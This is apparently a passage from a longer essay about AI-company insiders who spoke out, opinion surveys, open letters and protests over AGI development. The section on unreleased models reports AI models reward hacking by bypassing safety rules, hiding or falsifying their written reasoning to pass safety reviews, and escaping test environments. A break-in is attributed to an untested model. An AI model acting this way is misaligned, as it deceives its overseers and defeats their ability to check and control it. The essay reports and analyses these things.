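Scholars who criticise AGI as a goal mostly work from published papers and public statements. Employees of the developers have used models that no outsider has seen, and some know how much computing power managers gave to safety research. A number of them have gone public since 2024. A document from one employee can be enough to prove that a company broke a promise, but the concerns of those who speak up don't show what most of their colleagues think, because they are not a random sample of the staff.

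### The 2024 departures from OpenAI

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved the remaining members, about 25 people, to other groups.

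When Leike publicly explained his resignation from OpenAI, he complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, asked half a dozen people who knew the team's work about the second complaint. They all said the team never got close to 20 per cent, and that managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. Five of them said the shortage got worse after Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023, while one said it had been there from the start.

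The pledge left OpenAI room for interpretation. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20 per cent, which could have meant a fifth every year or almost nothing until the fourth year. But OpenAI disbanded the team within its first year, so anything it provided later could only have gone to similar work elsewhere in the company. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman thanked Leike and defended an approach based more on testing current models than on theories about future ones. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether safety researchers might do better inside the wider research group than in their own team, though he thought critics had good reason to be sceptical.

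In April 2026 The New Yorker published an investigation based on internal documents. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the magazine found that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware. This supports Leike's complaint about compute, although the figure comes from reporters and not from OpenAI. It also supports his broader charge about shiny products, but cannot prove it, because that charge is a judgement about priorities.

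The New Yorker also drew on memos by Sutskever and on more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Amodei had pushed for the Charter's promise to help a rival that came close to AGI first. As OpenAI closed its 2019 deal with Microsoft, he found that Microsoft could veto a merger with such a rival. If the notes are right, then within about a year of its publication the promise was much weaker than it looked. Notes from the time are better evidence than memories, but Amodei now runs OpenAI's main competitor, and outsiders have little to compare his notes with. An independent investigation into the allegations behind Altman's dismissal never produced a written report.

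Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI from 2022 to April 2024, had a different complaint, telling Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership and their ability to responsibly handle AGI". According to Fortune (2024), at least ten safety researchers had left by August, including the co-founder John Schulman. That is a lot for a small field, but researchers change jobs for many reasons, and most of those who left explained their reasons less fully than Leike did.

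### Equity in exchange for silence

One reason for their silence had already become public in May 2024, when Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the agreement that OpenAI gave to departing employees. Piper reported, in a passage quoted by Willison, that it forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

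Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Piper's report, Altman wrote that he was "genuinely embarrassed", had not known about the provision, and had never used it to take back anyone's equity. Vox then published more documents, including the founding paperwork, dated 10 April 2023, of the company that handles OpenAI's equity. Business Insider noted that Altman had signed it, and Gizmodo concluded that he did know about the terms. That conclusion goes a bit further than the evidence, since executives sign long documents they haven't read closely, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

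Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed the problem about a month earlier. In a blog post about the Vox report, Hasnain quotes a letter with Kwon's signature that plainly required departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their shares.

OpenAI removed the clause from its standard paperwork and told former employees that it would not enforce it, except where the non-disparagement agreement was mutual. In the forum thread *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, former staff described what they had signed. One had assumed that a strict reading was too absurd for OpenAI to have intended, and had since received an email offering a release. This allegation is better confirmed than any other by OpenAI's former employees, because the documents are public and the company admitted the practice and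 ended it.

Because of these terms, a former employee's silence between 2019 and May 2024 does not show whether that person was content. The clause was in force during the crisis of November 2023, when hundreds of current employees publicly backed Altman and former employees who sided with the board had a financial reason to keep quiet. Even after OpenAI withdrew the clause, it could decide who took part in sales of its private shares, so anyone still holding equity might have preferred not to annoy the company.

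### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that developers know much more than the public about the dangers of their systems and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Until governments supervise the companies properly, they wrote, employees are among the few people who can hold them to account. They added that ordinary whistleblower law offers limited help, since it mostly protects people who report crimes, and many risks from AI are not yet illegal.

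The signatories asked developers to make four commitments:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and not to punish critics through their vested equity;
- to give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
- to let them raise such concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
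- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most demanding because it would let an employee decide that the other channels had failed. The signatories limited it by accepting that employees should first use an anonymous channel if an adequate one exists.

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Seven signatories gave their names, but only one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked for an AI developer at the time. All four current OpenAI employees signed anonymously, which is consistent with the fear they described. Three leading computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

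The letter doesn't describe a specific dangerous decision. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that people at OpenAI were "recklessly racing to be the first there", but that is also a general judgement. Platformer asked about this gap in the title of its article, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* The signatories may have had no specific incidents to report, or confidentiality may have stopped them from reporting any. Outsiders can't tell which, and that was part of the signatories' case for changing the rules.

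### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Most public resignations over safety had been from OpenAI when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic and the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model is trained on vast quantities of data. His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight.

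"Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake for civilisation, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. Calcalist's *Gambling with our lives* quotes his view that such a gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack", a workplace chat program. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American developers more likely, but feared that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities.

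Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower, a word that usually means someone who exposes wrongdoing. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race eventually has to cut corners. He had been there only four months. His posts are best read as an informed objection to Anthropic's strategy, and they contain no evidence that the company broke its own rules.

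Coxon denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt", a suspicion that Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) attributes to some sceptics. His finances support his denial. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, and accusing OpenAI of irresponsibility was unlikely to raise their value.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, responded to the resignation by writing that "Jacob is correct" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that the company was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to get one (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). He called the risk from current models low (The Straits Times, *They're playing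 with our lives*, 2026).

Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, posting in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees tend to be more worried and that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). That month Amodei, the chief executive, argued for pacing, or slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

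Hubinger's 10 per cent got most of the attention, but it is a personal estimate and covers ten years. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, which is about four years away. Hubinger's admission about the plan is better evidence, because he would know whether Anthropic had one, and saying that it didn't was hardly in the company's interest a few weeks before it sold shares to the public.

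### Doubts about unreleased models

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

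Mills described two technical reasons for concern. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error and gets a reward for passing tests. As models improve, they also get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by bypassing a safety rule. Researchers have also relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people checking, which could let a model pass a safety review it should fail.

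An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and had already delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The Hugging Face break-in supports that objection, because the model responsible was unreleased and still being tested. In the replies Mills printed, neither company denied that its staff had these doubts.

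It is still unclear how widespread the doubts are, because two dozen sources are a small part of two companies with thousands of employees, and Mills gave no number for "many". Marks thought concern rose with seniority, while several of Mills's sources felt that executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks. They could both be right if the most worried senior people are researchers and not managers. The concern seems to have lasted for some months, since Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) had quoted a source in August on "a lot of real concern internally".

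### How much weight insiders deserve

An employee who gives up money to speak is probably sincere but can still be wrong. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain, wrongly, that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. Insiders know what today's models can do, which helps in judging next year's, but nobody has been able to observe whether a superintelligence would obey its makers.

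Developers also attract people who already take AGI seriously. Anthropic in particular recruits researchers who fear extinction, so finding that fear among its staff isn't very surprising. Someone who thinks AGI is a silly idea is less likely to apply and, if hired, would have little reason to resign in public. But employees who defend their company often own part of it. Surveys of researchers avoid some of these problems by asking people who did not volunteer an opinion.

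Secrecy makes these allegations harder to check. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their vested shares, so readers have to rely on his judgement of who they were. The allegations that have held up best concern things that leave a record, such as a contract, a computing budget or a break-in. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves announced the incidents Marks later cited, in which their models got out of test environments. Claims that a company's leaders are reckless can't be confirmed in the same way. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI dissolved another team, which was supposed to help ensure that AGI benefits everyone. A critic will see this as confirming Leike's complaint, but OpenAI could call it a reorganisation.

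### Whether to work at a developer at all

Coxon and Hubinger largely agree about the danger, but one left the industry and the other stayed. People who worry about AGI have argued for years, often with friends, about whether to work in the industry. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about the risks of AI, left the funder Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic. Others in the same circles tell anyone who asks to stay away from every company trying to build AGI.

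The first argument for joining one of these companies is the research a person can do there. Developers have the newest models, large amounts of computing power and many of the best colleagues, and safety researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have produced work that even opponents of the companies admire. A worried employee may also influence people who are not worried. An engineer who has lunch every day with someone who fears human extinction is more likely to think about it. If the company does something reckless, insiders can tell the public or object in writing, which leaves a record. And if a careful candidate turns the job down, the company may hire someone less careful.

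Critics answer that developers use much of their safety research commercially. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, which then made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. In the critics' view, a safety researcher at a developer speeds up the race while making the company look responsible, and confidentiality may prevent the researcher from taking a discovery elsewhere. The critics think someone good enough to get hired could do similar work at an independent evaluation group or go into policy.

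The critics also doubt that employees can influence a company from inside. New recruits won't see the most sensitive information, which companies reserve for senior people. An employee can usually blow the whistle only once, because managers will then keep that person away from anything important, so it is tempting to wait for a clear sign of disaster that may never come. OpenAI's Superalignment team supports the critics' argument. Its leaders were Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Leike, and even they couldn't get the chips the company had publicly pledged.

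Much of the critics' best evidence comes from people who took the jobs the critics advise against. If everyone who feared AGI had refused to work on it, Leike could not have reported the shortage of chips, Kokotajlo could not have refused the agreement, and Hubinger could not have admitted that there was no plan. A critic can reply that enough worried people already work at the developers and that one more would add little. That seems right for a junior engineer, but less so for someone who might run a safety team.

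The criticism also depends on the type of job. Critics have complained that the careers charity 80,000 Hours listed IT support and prompt-writing jobs at developers alongside safety research. It is much harder to argue that IT support at OpenAI makes AGI safer than to argue that studying deception in its models does.

Some critics want to go further and stigmatise the work. One of them argued in an online debate that people who say AGI could kill everyone's children, but stay friendly with those building it, will seem not to believe their own warning. He wanted people to denounce the builders as evil, and later to offer them a way back if they exposed what they had seen. He thought a decade of polite discussion had failed while salaries rose into the millions.

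Others who share his fears were willing to call the work evil, but not everyone who does it. They argued that a researcher who might gradually change her mind has less reason to do so once people have called her evil. An alignment researcher at OpenAI who lost family in the Holocaust objected to comparisons with Nazi officials and said they made him less inclined to talk to the people making them. Another participant replied that anyone who believes the work might end humanity can hardly be expected to treat it as an ordinary job.

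Stigma would probably work best on people who care what safety researchers think of them. If they are also a developer's most careful employees, driving them out would leave the work to less careful colleagues. Stigma could be more useful with students who have not yet chosen an employer and have no shares to give up.

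## What surveys, open letters and protests show

Surveys can include AI researchers who would never post a resignation letter and members of the public whom no developer has consulted. Open letters and protests attract people who already agree, but they can express more specific demands than a poll can.

### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times with nearly the same questions. It had 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. All the 2024 respondents had published at a leading conference or in a leading journal, according to its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project calls the 2024 survey the largest of its time, though its 2023 survey was larger.

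*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the main survey results for 2024. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to extinction or to "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Seventy-two per cent wanted higher priority for AI safety research. Most respondents were academics with no company affiliation, which counts against the idea that fear of extinction is only a sales pitch.

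The survey question covers people permanently losing control of their future as well as everyone dying, so it would be wrong to report that half of AI researchers see a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying. The question also has no deadline, unlike Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade.

Small changes in wording affect the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of a question. One asked how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, another asked the same about the next 100 years, and the third gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 41.2 and 51.4 per cent of respondents, depending on the version, put the chance above 10 per cent.

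The median answer was 10 per cent for the version about losing control and 5 per cent for the other two. But losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so no individual was inconsistent. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The difference between 5 and 10 per cent is too small to support much of a conclusion.

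The researchers surveyed did not agree on how likely AI was to wipe out humanity. Headlines nevertheless said that researchers put the chance at 5 per cent, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. When the survey question gave no deadline or cause, the median answer was 5 per cent, but some very high answers raised the mean to 16.2 per cent.

### Who chose to answer

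A survey can also mislead if worried people are more likely to reply. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method, using the 2023 survey as its example and describing the others as very similar. The project invited everyone it could contact who had published at six leading venues, about 20,000 researchers, and 15 per cent took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. AI Impacts paid respondents and sent many reminders, so that people with no strong feelings would have a reason to reply. About 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because of the questions on extinction.

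The best evidence against serious bias is that the median answer was also 5 per cent among respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and so had little reason to seek out the survey. Only 10.3 per cent of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Women were about a third less likely than average to reply and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers.

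Some researchers may still have ignored the invitation because they think speculation about the future of AI is silly. AI Impacts mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps a tenth of non-respondents stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace doubts the figure. If all of those people thought the risk was small, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the share of researchers who put the risk above 10 per cent would fall by about four percentage points. In the worst case, every non-respondent would put the risk below 10 per cent, and the more than a thousand researchers who put it higher would be only about 6 per cent of those AI Impacts contacted.

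Before a public event at Harvard, the organisers asked their audience a similar question. The median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), compared with 5 per cent for the original question in *Thousands of AI Authors*. The audience was self-selected, and people who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most, but this explains only part of the gap. The organisers had also added a condition about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and AI had improved between the two surveys.

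People who are skilled at building AI may not be good at predicting its effects on the world. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the basic concepts of AI safety. Critics of the companies could infer that researchers would worry more if they knew more, while sceptics could infer that the 5 per cent is a guess by people who have never studied the question. Grace accepts that the numbers are rough and not very reliable as forecasts. She claims only that they disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, which seems right.

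Researchers inside and outside the companies also disagree about how the danger would arise. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from developers and universities, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Alexander's claim that unaffiliated experts are as concerned as those at big companies may therefore be true of extinction in general but not of this route to it.

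None of this shows whether researchers think companies should try to build AGI, because wanting more safety research is compatible with both supporting Anthropic's mission and opposing it. A newer survey is more relevant to that question. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

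### What the American public thinks

Pollsters have asked the American public about AI in many ways, and the answers are mostly negative. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five polls that recruited people at random instead of letting anyone sign up, and all five found more negative views than positive ones. In Pew's surveys, people who were more concerned than excited about AI outnumbered those who were more excited than concerned by about two to one in 2021 and by more than five to one by June 2026.

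Other polls deal more directly with the companies and the speed of their work. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, included questions about AI companies' leaders and human survival. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll about the pace of development by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that set caution against competition with China.

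| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, 22–28 June 2026 | 3,488 US adults | Whether "the increased use of" AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned | 52% more concerned, 9% more excited, 37% in between |
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | US adults | How much they trust the leaders of AI companies | 3% a lot, 21% some, 29% not so much, 45% not at all |
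| The same | US adults | How concerned they are that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 38% very, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Fox News, December 2025 | US registered voters | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid |

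The result on trust is the most awkward for the companies, since they ask the public to rely on their judgement in pursuing their missions. It also fits Gallup's (2026) finding that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses in general "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

The finding that 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about human survival is weaker evidence than it seems. People can easily be "somewhat concerned" that something "could potentially" happen, and Quinnipiac did not ask how likely they thought it was. Roser slightly overstates the result by writing that 73 per cent believe there is such a risk. The 38 per cent who were very concerned are a better measure of serious worry, and that is still a lot of people for a danger that sounded like science fiction a few years ago.

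Americans don't have much faith in the government either. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* describes a poll in which 63 per cent of registered voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. This is a problem for critics who want elected officials to take decisions away from companies, because people may want someone to oversee AI without trusting anyone available to do it.

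A Quinnipiac University poll reported in March 2026 that Americans were using AI more while their views of it grew more negative. That supports Sigal Samuel's argument that using a chatbot is not the same as consenting to AGI.

AI practitioners are more hopeful about AI than the public, but the size of the gap varies between surveys. In 2025 Pew found that 56 per cent of AI experts and 17 per cent of the public had favourable views of AI's long-term impact. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), the figures were 33 per cent of practitioners and 10 per cent of the public. Views may have become less favourable between the two surveys, but the surveys also sampled different groups and used similar but not identical questions, so differences in method could explain part of the drop.

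### How a campaign's question differs from a pollster's

The Future of Life Institute (2025), which organised the 2023 pause letter, published a survey of American adults about advanced AI in October 2025. Campaign groups like the institute commission polls because they hope to use the results. Nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until someone proves the technology safe.

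Eleven months later, Quinnipiac University asked a similar question, offering four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. Support for stopping was less than half the campaign's figure, although one would have expected it to rise because the Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation had been in the news by then.

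The option of slowing down probably explains much of the difference. Someone who would support a pause when asked about it directly may prefer a milder option if offered one. The institute's own results also suggest this. If the same people answered both of its questions, at least a third supported both slow development and an immediate pause. They were probably expressing a general wish for caution, since development cannot be slowed and paused at once. The headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

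Campaigns can also influence people by including examples in survey questions. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans a neutral question in November, one that gave no reason to prefer either answer. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), by the progressive campaign group Demand Progress, asked 2,000 adults whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". Sixty-three per cent said yes. It is surprising that more didn't, since they only had to agree that such use was possible, and the question described it vividly.

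But campaigners' polls don't always produce the more extreme result. Demand Progress also asked whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 76 per cent agreed. Quinnipiac, an established pollster, found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", a drawback that Demand Progress's question didn't mention. Support for proof may have been lower because it is a stricter requirement than a standard. Support for regulation in general holds up much better than support for a halt when the wording changes.

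### What people object to

People can dislike AI without objecting to AGI as a goal. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Most Americans therefore seem closer to the critics of misuse than to Yudkowsky and Soares, who fear AI itself. Still, a third is a large share for the less familiar danger, and respondents had to choose one although many probably fear both.

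People worry at least as much about jobs. In March, seven in ten Americans told Quinnipiac they expected AI to cut jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried most about losing jobs, including his own, and described a future of self-driving trucks on the motorway day and night. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, which developers and politicians often cite as a reason to move quickly.

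Some objections are local. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll of 2,545 adults. A resident can oppose a data centre for its effect on the neighbourhood without having any view about superintelligence. Building elsewhere could satisfy that resident but not someone who thinks the project should not exist.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that more than half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligence. This is the most direct evidence of public opposition to the stated goals of companies such as Meta and Safe Superintelligence. But superintelligence is an unfamiliar idea, and people often form opinions on such ideas only when asked. Their answers might change if they heard a good argument that it could cure diseases, or that it could cause human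 extinction.

A survey question about AI alone also can't show how high a priority it is, since a parent may be very worried about AI and still vote on rent or health care. Ortutay and Sanders reported that data centres had taken a prominent role in major political races before the 2026 midterm elections, while few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI. AI had therefore reached electoral politics, mainly through data centres, which are visible to the public. It was less clear how voters who opposed AGI could act on that view at the ballot box.

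### Three open letters

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Steve Wozniak and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The total is a poor measure of expert opinion, because anyone could sign online and some early signatures were fake.

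No leading developer paused. Sam Altman said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not then training GPT-5. Musk started xAI the same year. Timnit Gebru and other critics of the companies who focus on AI's present harms also objected, arguing that the letter dwelt on imagined dangers and neglected people AI was already hurting.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, took the opposite approach and asked for almost nothing. Its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* ranks the danger of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as "a global priority". The organisers wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns openly. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

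Those signatures let critics quote the companies' leaders against them. But the sentence left every company free to continue. Someone who thinks AGI should never exist could sign it, and so could someone who thinks that reducing the risk means building AGI first.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 100,000 people signed. The early signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as the conservative strategist Steve Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The heads of the leading developers did not sign. Microsoft formed its superintelligence team the following month.

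The range of signatories supports the polls, which also find concern in both parties. In Pew's June poll, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited. The statement also gave public opinion a new role, since under its terms no developer could proceed without strong public support, however confident scientists were. It did not define strong support or specify whether it had to come from every country or only from those where the companies work.

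Company leaders signed the letter that required nothing of them but not the ones that would have stopped their work. In July 2026, 1,171 of their employees went somewhat further and signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support tools for a deliberate slowdown, though not to use them yet.

### Hunger strikes and marches

In September 2025, a few protesters went on hunger strike to pressure individual companies. Guido Reichstadter sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and refused food for about a month, demanding that the company stop racing towards AGI. Michaël Trazzi began a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's London office, where Denys Sheremet joined him. Trazzi stopped after about a week and Sheremet after just over two.

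Trazzi made a narrower demand than Reichstadter. He wanted Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing its most advanced models if the other leading developers agreed to do the same. This would have required nothing of the company unless its rivals also agreed, and it addressed the race directly. A developer that believes what it says about competition should find this easier to accept than a demand to stop alone.

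Neither company gave the commitment the strikers wanted. Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would probably back a joint pause, which came close to what Trazzi had asked for, but there is no evidence that the hunger strike changed his mind.

The San Francisco march of 11 July 2026, which Huo mentions, had the slogan "Stop the AI Race". The slogan suits a broad movement because people can object to the race without agreeing on whether anyone should build AGI more slowly.

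A hunger strike by three people shows how strongly they feel, but very little about how many others agree. Polls are better at measuring how common a view is than how strongly people hold it, since telling an interviewer that AI is moving too fast takes a few seconds and little effort. The small number of strikers therefore does not mean that the public is content, nor does the 64 per cent support for slower progress mean that a mass movement is about to form.

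### Whether the public shares the missions

Polls can test the companies' claim to act on behalf of humanity, though a poll on OpenAI's mission would probably find wide support, since few people would object to AGI benefiting everyone. The disagreement is about whether these companies should build it, how fast, and who should supervise them. On those points the American public mostly sides with the critics, and it is hard to see how a company could claim the public's informed consent.

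Public opinion matters most to the objection that developers are imposing a risk without permission, and much less to the objection that AGI is too dangerous to build. Even if every American admired Altman, a superintelligence with faulty goals would be no easier to control. Likewise, the fact that 53 per cent of Americans expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives is no evidence that it will.

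Even on consent, the polls are limited because they cover only Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population. OpenAI has promised to benefit all of humanity, and people in Lagos or Jakarta have as much at stake in that promise as voters in Ohio.

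## The comparison with oil companies and other contested technologies

Critics of AI developers often compare them to oil companies. Foreign oil companies helped change the climate in Lagos and Jakarta, and nobody asked people there for their consent either. Scott Alexander made the best-known comparison in March 2023, in his Astral Codex Ten response to OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*.

### A promise to be careful later

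Alexander asked readers to imagine an excellent statement on climate change from ExxonMobil. The company calls preventing climate change its core value, has talked at length with leading environmentalists, and promises to do everything they want once climate change "starts to be a real threat". An environmentalist might feel grateful at first, then wonder whether there is one easily noticed point at which climate change becomes a threat, whether that point has already passed, and whether the company plans to carry on as usual until then. Even honest executives might wait for a final proof that never comes, because they can go on pumping oil until it does.

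OpenAI's statement left Alexander with the same doubts. The company did not apologise for what it had done and did not plan to stop. He still found the promise more believable from OpenAI than he would have from ExxonMobil, because an AI company can have real reasons to move quickly at first and carefully later. However, he doubted the reasons he could think of. He also thought critics should thank OpenAI and hold it to its word. He wrote that a firmer version of the Charter's clause on helping a rival would be like ExxonMobil legally binding itself to behave as environmentalists want once warming passes 1.5°C, which would be a little strange but still meaningful.

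The likeness flatters the clause, because scientists can measure 1.5°C of warming and nobody can measure a rival's values.

### The "fossil fuel community"

Alexander had already used oil to make a different point in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* (2022). He imagined a single "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Shell work on "fossil fuel capabilities", Greenpeace and the Sierra Club work on "fossil fuel safety", and everyone goes to the same parties. Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked like this. Two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, and people who feared AI had helped to found both companies and Anthropic.

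Readers kept asking him why people with these fears didn't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He answered that a shaming campaign would mostly hurt the developers whose staff cared about safety. If those developers slowed down, companies that cared less, such as Facebook, would take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040, from Facebook in 2044 or from China in 2048. He added that safety researchers could also lose their funding and their access to new models, and that ordinary AI researchers might come to see safety researchers the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists.

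Alexander had made up the dates, and he admitted that a lot depended on them. If the choice were between 2030 and 2060, the extra thirty years might give alignment researchers so much time that even a careless company would end up using their methods.

*The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a reply to Alexander from the research project AI Impacts, gives a simpler reason for the friendliness. Safety researchers and the people building more powerful AI both tend to believe that humanity should aim for a technological utopia and that AGI is the best tool for getting there. They disagree mainly about how hard it will be to make AGI safe.

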